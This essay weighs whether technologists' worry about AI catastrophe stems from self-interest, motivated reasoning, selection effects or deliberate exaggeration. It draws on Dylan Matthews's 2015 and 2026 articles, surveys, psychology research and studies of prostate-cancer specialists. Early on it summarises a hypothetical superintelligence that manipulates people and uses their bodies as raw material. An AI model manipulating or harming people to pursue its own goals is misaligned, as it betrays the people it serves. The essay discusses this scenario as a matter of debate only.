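# Do technologists worry about AI risk because it suits them? Motivated reasoning and self-interest on both sides

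## The charge and the people it is aimed at

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of the people who worry about it are technologists, meaning people who work in software, computer science, AI research or the technology business. Critics have long suspected that technologists hold this belief because it suits them. They say it makes everything depend on technical skill, lets altruists keep well-paid technology jobs, and gives believers meaning and status. Believers reply that people who dismiss the risk have interests too.

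The worry owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who rejects the argument, summarized it in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In his summary, a machine's intelligence might pass the human level very quickly, and the machine would then pursue its own goals by manipulating people or simply by using their bodies as raw material. The view has since become more definite. According to Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), many people in and around AI safety now expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They expect machines far more capable than any human to follow quickly, and the world to change radically soon after that.

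Concern about AI risk extends well beyond the people who do AI safety work, which is technical, policy or campaigning work to reduce that risk. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Alexander, who has defended the worriers for years, uses the figures to show that experts outside the big AI companies are as concerned as those inside. But the figures can't settle whether technologists worry because it suits them, since conference researchers are technologists too. A critic can attribute their answers to self-interest about as easily as a defender can attribute them to expertise.

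Much of the argument about motives has taken place around effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare charities, but first they compare causes, the problems to which a person might give money or a career, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk. They ask how much harm each problem does, how much of it people could prevent, and whether anybody is already working on it. They are usually deciding where the next dollar should go, not how to divide the total. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander estimated that the world gave about $50 billion a year to fighting global poverty and less than $5 million to AI risk. Somebody who urged a friend to donate to AI risk might therefore mean only that it deserved more than one ten-thousandth of the money.

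In 2015 effective altruists clearly ranked global poverty first, but in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risk and global health tied for first. About 1,850 effective altruists rated each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority, and roughly 70% put each of these two at or near top priority. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement rated AI risk higher and global health lower than the others did.

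One way to serve a chosen cause is earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, a guide from a careers organisation in the movement, describes this as taking a better-paid job and donating much of the extra money to people who work on the problem directly. Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) goes through the organisation's arithmetic for doctors, using quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. An average doctor's treatments save about 4 of these a year. The same doctor earns around $150,000, and donating a tenth of that to a very effective charity could save about 300. The donation would save more even if the figure for treatment were fifty times too low, so it makes sense to ask whether another job would pay still more.

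This method isn't specific to AI, and it isn't always comfortable. The Daily Herald profiled a NASA engineer named Ottens who, with his wife, gave away $49,000 in 2018, 27% of their combined salary, mainly to animal advocacy charities. He looked for the most stressful job he could stand, because stressful jobs usually paid better and he could donate the difference.

### The 2015 article

The charge became well known through Dylan Matthews, then a reporter at Vox. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote about attending the Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from July 31 to August 2 that year.

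He wrote as a sympathiser. He said effective altruism had already saved lives, and he admired its attention to farm animals. But he was bothered by its membership ("very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers") and by its shift from global poverty, where it began, towards research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. "At the risk of overgeneralizing", he wrote, the computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He also made a broader and harsher charge, that the movement's ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests" of its members rather than a wish to help real people.

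Matthews made two accusations without separating them. One, implied by the word "interests", is that people worry about AI risk because they gain from it. The other is that they persuade one another. People with the same training who talk mostly among themselves can reach a conclusion that nobody in the group is placed to challenge, whether or not any of them profits from it. Matthews returned to this second accusation elsewhere in the article, where he blamed the "AI obsession" on intellectual blinders that came from the movement's demographics. He did not suggest that anyone was lying.

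Accounts differed on how much AI dominated the conference. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) highlighted Matthews's remark that the "most hyped event" was a panel on AI risk, with Elon Musk, Bostrom, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk charity. Alexander, who had not attended, counted about thirty events in the programme, of which one was explicitly about AI and two more were about threats to human survival in general. He also cited a survey of 813 effective altruists, in which only 77 had donated to Soares's institute, compared with 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought even this overstated the interest in AI, because the AI-risk websites had done the best job of publicising the survey.

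Both men may have been right about that weekend, because a printed programme is weak evidence of what people discuss over lunch. But Matthews was closer to right about the trend. In the comments under his post, Alexander said he would bet that concern with AI was shrinking as a share of the movement, though he admitted that he lacked good statistics. Pedersen and Moss report that the priority respondents give to AI risk has risen steadily since the survey began asking about it. We can't tell from the rise alone why it happened, because self-interest, good arguments, or simply watching AI improve would each produce it.

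Matthews separately objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. People at the conference told him that the slightest cut in the odds of extinction outweighs all work on poverty, because 10⁵² people might one day live. He answered that nobody can tell a chance that Alexander wrote out as 10⁻¹⁷ from one of 10⁻⁶⁶. Whether this objection to their argument holds doesn't depend on whether they had anything to gain.

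The line about computer science majors was the part of the article that lasted. Ryan Carey (2015) disputed the article in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* and noted that it already had thousands of shares. In December, Robert Wiblin (2015) wrote in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* that he had encountered the claim several times in various forms. The conference had been on the record for journalists. Its organisers changed that rule for every later event, and Matthews says he was the reason.

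### The 2026 reversal

In April 2026, Matthews (2026) wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He takes back his dismissal of the technology, which did not exist in 2015 and which he had thought too speculative to deserve the movement's attention, and of the people who took it seriously. At the conference he had talked with Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris. Olah, who was then working on AI at Google, went on to cofound the AI company Anthropic and, by Matthews's account, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Askell, who was writing a philosophy PhD, is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Shlegeris, who was a software engineer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety work. All three staked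 their careers on AI mattering a great deal, which Matthews had thought was a bad bet.

He traces the mistake to two habits of thought. He had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock, and neither was happening. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. He also disliked anything that seemed futuristic. He could think about self-driving cars, because companies were already testing them, but he resisted thinking about a machine that could outwit a human.

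Matthews says he now trusts this community much more, partly because of its forecasting record, but he does not say that he should have adopted its members' estimates of the danger, which varied then and still do. He remains sceptical of forecasts of 30% economic growth a year. He regrets having refused to take the possibility seriously.

Looking back, he says that in 2015 he feared seeing the movement "nerdsniped", slang for what happens when a clever person gets so absorbed in a fascinating puzzle that they drop everything else. That is a gentler diagnosis than class interest. He does not return to the question of motives, and he neither repeats nor retracts his earlier words about class position.

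The outcome doesn't settle the matter for Matthews either. Olah, Askell and Shlegeris could have been right about AI and still have had mixed reasons for believing in it, since many true beliefs are also convenient. A reader who shares the skepticism of the 2015 article might add that the careers Matthews offers as evidence of good judgment also brought influence and, for the cofounder of a major AI company, presumably a lot of money. But hardly anyone could have counted on that in 2015, when Matthews met the three and thought they were wasting their effort. It would be odd to explain their choice by rewards they had little reason to expect.

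Matthews now has a job that invites suspicion. He works for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which said when it changed its name that it would keep supporting effective altruist organisations. One of its programmes is a Navigating Transformative AI Fund. His staff page, *Dylan Matthews*, gives his start date as December 2025, four months before the essay. He works on a different fund, a $120 million one for economic growth and technological progress, and Coefficient Giving lists state capacity among his areas. The essay openly mentions his employer. Even so, anyone who found the 2015 article persuasive can turn its reasoning on its author, who is now praising a community that his employer funds.

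Matthews was also close to the movement before he took the job. While still at Vox, he admitted in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (Matthews, 2022) that he found it "somewhat hard to write dispassionately" about the movement. A suspicion of this kind is easy to raise, and the person under suspicion can almost never clear it up. But it doesn't undermine most of the essay, because who pays Matthews's salary doesn't change what Olah did.

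### Three claims inside the charge

This charge differs from other suspicions about motive now in circulation. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. On this view, its fault is going too easy on the industry. Alexander describes and rejects a story in which the companies themselves talk up extinction to raise their share prices or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. The charge that grew out of Matthews's article concerns what technologists sincerely find it easy to believe, and it contains three claims.

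- The cause makes technologists' skills decisive. If AI is the most pressing problem and technical research is the remedy, then the people the world most needs are the ones who can already program. Matthews's line about computer science majors is this claim and no more.
- The cause protects their income. An altruist who might otherwise feel obliged to leave for a charity or a clinic can stay in a well-paid technology job, either donating part of the salary or doing AI safety work at a company that pays well for it.
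- The cause supplies meaning and status. The believer gets a part in saving humanity, and standing among peers who share the belief. Cegłowski subtitled his talk "The Idea That Eats Smart People", which at least locates the appeal in the audience.

A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs different evidence. Salary figures, for example, would do much to test the claim about income but would not test the claim about meaning.

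The symmetry reply is that comparable interests could also explain why other people dismiss AI risk, so pointing to motives favours neither side. The obvious example is a technologist whose pay depends on building AI. Wiblin gave an early version of this reply in 2015, when he wrote that biases could push people towards either view and that accusing opponents of bias helps little without evidence of the biases' relative size.

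## Motivated reasoning, self-interest, selection and deliberate exaggeration

Suppose a programmer at an AI safety charity says there is a 9% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a critic replies that of course she would say that. He could mean that she wanted to believe it and this biased her reasoning, which is motivated reasoning. He could mean only that her salary depends on it, which is self-interest, whether or not it affects her thinking. He could mean that charities like hers attract people who were already worried, which is a selection effect. Or he could mean that she privately puts the chance at 1% and says 9% because it brings in donations, which is deliberate exaggeration. These accusations need different evidence, and the first and last can't both explain her 9% figure, because someone who exaggerates deliberately doesn't believe the figure she gives.

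### Motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade a neutral observer. As they build that case, what they want to believe affects which memories come to mind, which rules of inference they apply, and how hard they look for flaws. The resulting argument looks respectable to them, and they don't realise that a different wish would have led them to different evidence and perhaps to the opposite conclusion.

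One of the experiments in her review shows both the bias and its limits. Klein and Kunda told people that they would play a history trivia game with a certain man, and showed them a sample of his answers, all correct. People who expected him as a partner rated his ability higher than people who expected him as an opponent. The future opponents also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. But even they rated him above average, because they couldn't dismiss the correct answers they had seen.

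The same limit applies to the charge against technologists. A programmer needs an argument that satisfies her before she can believe in AI risk, even if the belief flatters programmers. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that the bias seems most common where information is ambiguous and easy to bend. The case for AI risk in 2015 fits that description well, since it concerned machines that did not exist. That left plenty of room for bias, as much among people who wanted to dismiss the danger as among those who wanted to believe in it.

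Kunda found good evidence that wanting to be accurate makes people think harder and usually reduces their errors. But she suspected that when people also want a particular answer, the extra effort may go into building a better case for it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. Later research on whether skilled reasoners are less prone to the bias has had mixed results, according to Hutmacher and colleagues. So the cleverness and earnestness of effective altruists aren't much of a defence against the charge of motivated reasoning, though they aren't evidence for it either.

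In a comment on a blog post about conflicts of interest, a consultant described how he had favoured a client without realising it. In the 1990s he analysed the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the startup that was developing it. The company never pressured him, and his contract let him publish without showing it the work first. It also paid him well and treated him to good dinners and pleasant trips. About ten years after they had parted on friendly terms, he reread his article. At almost every point where he had to choose a number or method, he had leaned slightly towards the device, so what he had presented as the ordinary case was closer to the best case. The journal's reviewers had missed the bias because each choice was reasonable on its own, and he had sincerely thought he was being objective.

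Small leanings like his compound quickly. If an analysis multiplies ten estimates together and each is 10% too favourable, the result is about 2.6 times too high, since 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. People often estimate AI risk in a similar way, by listing the things that would all have to happen for a catastrophe, giving each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. With six steps at 50% each, the risk comes to about 1.6%. At 60% each it is 4.7%, and at 40% each it is 0.4%. The highest result is more than eleven times the lowest, yet hardly anyone could object to any of these probabilities on questions this uncertain. Somebody who wanted the risk to be large or small could therefore change the result substantially while keeping every estimate reasonable.

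#### Two signs to look for

An error by itself doesn't show motivated reasoning, because everybody makes errors. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, but if people's wishes influence their reasoning, their errors should lean towards the answer they wanted, and careful reanalysis should usually weaken that answer.

In 2021 a researcher within effective altruism looked for these two signs in the movement's own published estimates. He found several cases that fit:

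- Animal Charity Evaluators rates animal charities by how much good they do. Critics who went through its calculations in 2018 found errors that mostly made the charities look better.
- ALLFED plans how to feed people after a global disaster. A reviewer with no connection to it recalculated its cost-effectiveness and got noticeably lower figures.
- 80,000 Hours counts the people whose careers it has changed. When Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy questioned some of those behind its biggest claimed successes, several said it had played a much smaller part than it had reported.

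He called his essay half-baked and agreed when a reader objected that his examples were a selective sample. He thought they were strong evidence that some motivated reasoning exists in effective altruism, but not enough to say that it is common. He suggested that a proper test would go through all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample of them. Reanalysis can only find problems in calculations that people publish, and ALLFED's reviewer cautioned that the charity was unusual for its openness, not for the quality of its numbers.

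None of these cases is about AI. The researcher found few cost-effectiveness calculations of any kind to reanalyse for work on the long-term future. His examples therefore provide almost no direct evidence on whether technologists worry about AI because it suits them. His test could still be applied to forecasts of AI progress, for example, which can eventually be checked. If believers had wanted AI to become powerful soon, and the wish had affected their judgment, their forecasts should have been consistently too early. The forecasting record that persuaded Matthews is some evidence against this. But somebody can predict well what AI will be able to do and still misjudge how dangerous it will be, and no one can yet check estimates of extinction risk.

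#### Wanting and already believing

Psychologists have replicated the basic effect of motivated reasoning many times, but nearly all research on the subject faces a further difficulty. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so an observer sees the same behaviour whether the desire or the prior belief is behind it. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. A programmer may find the argument for AI risk persuasive because it makes her important, or because she has spent fifteen years watching software do what its developers wrote instead of what they meant.

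Kunda tried to separate the effect of self-interest from that of prior beliefs in an experiment of her own. She gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. She found no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious. To run a similar test for AI risk, a researcher would need people with similar knowledge of AI but different amounts to gain from the conclusion. Comparing programmers with nurses wouldn't work, because they differ in both.

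### Self-interest

Self-interest is what someone stands to gain if they hold a belief or if other people accept it. It is easy to document, since salaries, shares and job titles often leave records, but we can infer little from it about how the person reasoned. The medical-device consultant had the same interest as a consultant who knowingly faked the numbers. Someone with an interest may also be right, as a roofer who gains by telling you that you need a new roof may be.

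Self-interest might bias a person's reasoning, draw people who already hold a belief into paid work, or give them a reason to lie. It may also have no effect. A critic who shows that AI safety researchers earn good salaries has found a possible cause of their stated views, but still needs to show that the salaries affected those views.

Timing can help here, as it did with Olah, Askell and Shlegeris, who took AI seriously before they could have counted on much money from it. But money may not be the most important reward. Hutmacher and colleagues think the best predictor of how strongly people will defend a view may be how much it matters to their identity, although they say this needs more research. If so, a programmer's view of herself as someone who solves hard problems could affect her judgment more than her pay does, and it would be much harder to find out about.

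### Selection effects

A cryptocurrency trader once noticed that almost all the startups entering his field had business plans that made sense only if bitcoin rose more than fivefold. Their founders thought it would. Even if everyone had estimated bitcoin's future without bias, the industry would still have filled with optimists, because the pessimists would have chosen other work.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of selection can be. If 1,000 people's estimates of some risk are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, their average is 5%. If only those above 8% think the problem is serious enough to change careers for, the 200 people who enter the field will have an average estimate of 9%. A journalist who asks these specialists will hear a figure almost twice the average of the original thousand, even without bad reasoning, financial self-interest or lying. If only those above 9% write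 essays and give talks, the public will hear an average of 9.5%. Similar selection may occur among those who argue that the risk is negligible.

Which average is more reliable depends on why the estimates differ. If the thousand people studied the question equally well and differ only by luck, 5% is the better guide and the field worries too much. If the 200 have higher estimates because they looked into it more carefully, the field's 9% may be closer to the truth. Critics can't treat high estimates among AI safety workers as a sign of bias, because selection would produce them even if everyone were unbiased. For the same reason, defenders can't treat agreement among those workers as though hundreds of people had reached the same conclusion independently.

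The survey of conference researchers that Alexander cites is less affected by selection than a poll of AI safety workers would be, since its respondents had chosen AI research but mostly not AI safety. Some selection remains, because people who expect AI to come to nothing presumably don't often become AI researchers.

Selection also bears on Matthews's complaint that tech workers dominated effective altruism. An unusual membership matters only if the trait that makes it unusual also affects what members conclude. If all the movement's leaders were left-handed, for example, that would be no reason to doubt its views on malaria. Being a technologist could plausibly affect someone's views on AI, but not necessarily in a discreditable way. Technologists might overrate the problems that their skills can solve, or they might have understood sooner than others what AI would be able to do.

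Asking when people became worried can help separate selection from motivated reasoning. If selection explains their worry, AI safety workers already had high estimates of AI risk when they applied for the job. If the job causes motivated reasoning, their estimates should rise after they start, or at least not fall when the evidence gets weaker. Even a rise would be ambiguous, because new employees also learn things and colleagues persuade each other. But if researchers interviewed people before and after they entered the field and found no rise, that would weaken the case that the job biases their beliefs.

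### Deliberate exaggeration

People who allege deliberate exaggeration usually accuse AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that favour you over your competitors. By calling it a "strategy", Sacks implied that the fear-mongering was deliberate. He held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

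Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, also defended the company, calling it "one of the good guys". Hoffman sounds as if he was protecting his investment, but you evidently can't predict what people will say about Anthropic just from knowing that they have a stake in it. Joe Lonsdale has also invested in the company, and he later took the opposite side. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports his warning that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could leave a few firms in control of the industry.

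The accusation returned with more force in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Within days Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, urged readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution, because predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

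#### The version that doesn't need liars

The most persuasive recent version comes from Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that AI companies spend enormous sums, and that to justify trillion-dollar valuations they have to convince investors that their product is equally powerful. A technology that could end humanity is about as powerful as a technology can be, and it should easily handle everyday tasks such as answering email. So the warnings help sell the product, "intentional or not", and they can do so even if the danger is real. Less than two months after he wrote, Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

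Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes a similar argument. It uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour rejects the theory behind the warnings and thinks they distract from harm that AI is already doing, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

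This makes the argument much harder to refute, because evidence that the worriers are sincere no longer counts against it. It also means Serazio and Seymour have given up the claim that anyone is exaggerating on purpose. Their remaining claim is about the effect of the warnings, which doesn't by itself explain why people give them. When a doctor warns parents about measles, vaccine manufacturers sell more vaccine, but we wouldn't conclude that this is why she warned them.

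A selection effect could connect a company's interests to its employees' public statements even if every employee is sincere. Political donors can fund candidates who already agree with them, without changing anyone's mind. Similarly, a company that profited from alarming statements could promote the employees who already believe and make them, and approve their interviews. This is one possible answer to Seymour's question of why a company would let a senior employee talk publicly about extinction.

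But it isn't clear that the warnings benefit the companies that make them. When Amodei warned of an employment crisis just after unveiling a model that only a few partners could use, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "fear-based marketing" and said that doom talk hadn't helped. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported his remark alongside a Pew finding that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Altman runs a rival company, so he is hardly neutral, and he was talking about jobs, not extinction. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a related point, that a company sounds either hypocritical or manipulative when it warns of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. Investors may react differently from the public. Serazio's case would be stronger with evidence that companies that warn of extinction raise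 money on better terms than those that don't.

#### The reply

Alexander answered the accusation in October 2026, and his best evidence concerns when people voiced their worries and whether doing so helped their companies. In October 2013 Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a long recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race between companies in which safety would suffer. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Hedley suggested to its executives that AI companies might form a coalition to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win, which suggests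 that Brockman, at least, didn't think of the danger as a selling point.

Other people left jobs or risked losing money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risk (Fortune, 2026). These cases make it very hard to believe that the warnings are mainly an invention of company marketing departments.

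The reply is weaker for Altman, whose record fits the accusation better than Amodei's. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he cofounded OpenAI, partly because of such fears. By November 2023, when OpenAI was a large business, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and by 2026 he was accusing a competitor of selling fear. He may have talked up the danger while he needed recruits and money, then talked it down once he had customers and regulators to reassure, but his record would look the same if he had honestly changed his mind. Only evidence of what he privately believed at each point could show which explanation is right.

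The main difference between deliberate exaggeration and self-deception is whether the speaker believes what she says. Someone who exaggerates deliberately doesn't, so we can hope to catch her by comparing her public statements with her private messages, bets or retirement plans. Someone whose reasoning is motivated does, so the same comparison would find no discrepancy. The 2013 discussion is good evidence that Amodei wasn't lying, but critics who say that technologists have fooled themselves never claimed that he was, and it is no evidence that he had weighed the arguments fairly. Even if the medical-device consultant had proved his sincerity by handing over all his letters, his numbers would still have been wrong.

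## Whether the cause makes programmers' skills decisive

Matthews's line about computer science majors compresses an argument with three steps:

- Reducing AI risk takes computer science.
- People like to believe that their own skills matter most.
- Technologists worry about AI largely because they like to believe this.

The conclusion could be false even if both of the earlier claims are true. Stopping an epidemic takes epidemiologists, who presumably enjoy feeling important as much as anyone does, but we don't usually think this is why they worry about epidemics. A critic needs more, such as evidence that technologists worry more than equally well-informed people whose skills the cause doesn't need.

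In 2015, only some of the work on AI risk required computer science. By its own account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the best-known AI-risk charity, spent 2013 to 2018 on foundational mathematical problems, which most programmers have no training in. Carey, replying to Matthews that summer, listed other things that worried people were already doing, such as rallying researchers, reporting to politicians and forecasting technology. Wiblin remembered that most of the early worriers, himself included, thought they weren't qualified to help. Engineering became more important later, as AI systems appeared that researchers could take apart and test. People can find a belief flattering only in ways they know about at the time, so a programmer who took up AI risk in 2010 thinking that the problem needed mathematicians wasn't flattering herself as a programmer.

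### What specialists recommend

There is good evidence from medicine that specialists favour what they can do themselves. For *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists*, Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues (2000) surveyed a random sample of American doctors who treat prostate cancer, by mail, in 1998. Replies came from 504 urologists, who remove the prostate surgically, and 559 radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation (response rates of 64% and 76%). For men who had an intermediate-grade tumour that hadn't spread, and who could otherwise expect to live more than ten years, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought that surgery and external radiation were equally good. For most types of tumour, each group was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other one.

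The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of complications, so they weren't simply working from different facts about side effects. But the evidence on benefits was weak enough to allow motivated reasoning. AHRQ (2000), the US government agency that sponsored the survey, noted that no randomised trial had yet proved that either treatment improved patients' outcomes, or that either was useless.

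Doctors who fill in a questionnaire might be picturing different patients. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, avoided this problem by studying 108 men who each saw both kinds of specialist, and recording their appointments. Urologists recommended surgery to 79% of the men and radiation to 31%, while radiation oncologists recommended surgery to 57% and radiation to 68%. The two specialists fully agreed about only 33 of the 108 men. One of the researchers, Angela Fagerlin, told Clarke (2023), in *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations*, that they had chosen a clinic where the two specialties worked together and respected each other because they expected less disagreement there.

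Fees don't seem to be the whole explanation. Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* describes a 1988 survey in which specialists said what they would choose if they had the cancer themselves. Among American urologists, 79% chose surgery, while 92% of radiation oncologists chose radiation. A urologist earns nothing from his own operation and has to live with the side effects, so these doctors apparently believed their own advice.

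It is harder to say why they believed it. A urologist has learned from surgeons, knows the research on surgery best, and has watched many of his own patients recover. He may have become a surgeon because he already thought surgery worked. He may also operate so well that surgery really is the best thing he can offer. Fagerlin mentions specialty training as a possible source of the bias. Any of these could explain his belief without a wish to feel important. Fowler's survey can't show whether that wish played a part, because every urologist who answered had both the training and a skill to be proud of, and the same problem arises with technologists.

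On survival, the radiation oncologists who had called surgery and radiotherapy equal were closer to the truth than the urologists. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,643 British men randomly assigned to surgery, radiotherapy, or monitoring with treatment only if necessary. After a median of 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 2.2% of the surgery group, 2.9% of the radiotherapy group and 3.1% of the monitored group. Chance could easily explain differences that small, although the cancer had spread about twice as often in the monitored group.

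But both specialties had probably undervalued leaving the cancer alone. In Fowler's survey, fewer than a quarter of either group would have recommended watchful waiting even for the least aggressive tumours, although AHRQ noted that men with such tumours appeared to live a normal lifespan without aggressive treatment. Comparing urologists with radiation oncologists couldn't have revealed a bias towards treatment that both groups shared. Comparing only different sorts of technologist could similarly miss a leaning towards technical solutions that all of them had.

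Specialists' preferences can also change. Xu, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low-risk prostate cancer*, surveyed 225 urologists and 95 radiation oncologists in Michigan and Georgia, and found that the urologists were now more likely to recommend monitoring. This isn't entirely against the urologists' interests, since 99% of them said they provided monitoring themselves. Also, only 36% of the doctors contacted took part. Still, the result is very different from 1998, and it suggests that specialists' preference for using their own skills can weaken when there is better evidence.

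A more basic limitation of the medical comparison is that Fowler's doctors were choosing a treatment for a patient who definitely had cancer, whereas technologists are accused of believing in a danger because they have the skills to address it. The closest evidence in the survey is that 43% of radiation oncologists but only 16% of urologists would routinely screen men of 80 and over. Surgeons seldom operate on men that old, so perhaps radiation oncologists were keener to screen them because they could still offer treatment. That is only one question, though, and Fowler and colleagues didn't survey doctors who offer neither surgery nor radiation. So the medical evidence gives us good reason to expect worried programmers to favour remedies that involve programming, but much less reason to think that they worry because they can program.

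### Who worried first

Wiblin replied in December 2015 that the early believers were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked across several fields. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. He said that many computer scientists had since come to agree, but that they had been more resistant than people in related fields. He added that almost everyone he knew who was especially worried about AI had originally expected to use their skills well on another problem, such as poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI risk to feel useful.

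If Wiblin is right, this counts against the charge. If flattery were the main cause, the people the belief flattered most should have accepted it first. But he was relying on memory, gave no figures, was describing people he knew, and belonged to the group he was defending.

Researchers could check most of these claims. SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, opened in February 2000, and a researcher could find out what its regular contributors had studied. To test whether computer scientists were resistant, we would want surveys from the same year in which computer scientists, philosophers and mathematicians answered the same question. The claim about other causes is the hardest to check, because people's memories of their old plans may change to suit their new ones. Career plans they wrote down before they became worried would be much better evidence.

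Any such check also has to account for how many programmers the movement has. Suppose it has 1,000 members, 200 of them put AI first, and half of those 200 are programmers. If the movement has 400 programmers, then 25% of programmers put AI first, compared with about 17% of everybody else. If it has 600, the percentages are reversed, and programmers are the less worried group. A reporter who met the 200 at a conference would see the same mix of people in both cases. Matthews's observation that tech workers dominated the movement therefore doesn't show whether being a tech worker made anybody more likely to worry about AI.

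Wiblin's point about other causes is also weaker than it looks. The charge is that AI risk makes technologists' skills *decisive*, which is much more flattering than being useful. Someone who expected to be useful in fighting poverty could still enjoy discovering that she was one of the few people able to prevent human extinction.

His history has at least one prominent exception, too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally wanted to write the program himself. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists his "Coding a Transhuman AI", which appeared two months before the institute was founded. But his case hardly supports the charge, because he thought programming was decisive before he thought AI was dangerous. He didn't need the danger to make his skills important.

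The same is true of anyone who builds AI for a living. If she wants to feel that her work is the best thing she could be doing for the world, she can tell herself that AI will cure diseases or end poverty. Deciding that it might kill everyone would be a strange way to get that feeling, because it makes her current job part of the problem. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. He is warning about the consequences of work he was good at. Someone in this position could feel useful again by moving to technical safety research, but that often requires a different background from ordinary AI work, so she can't count on being good at it.

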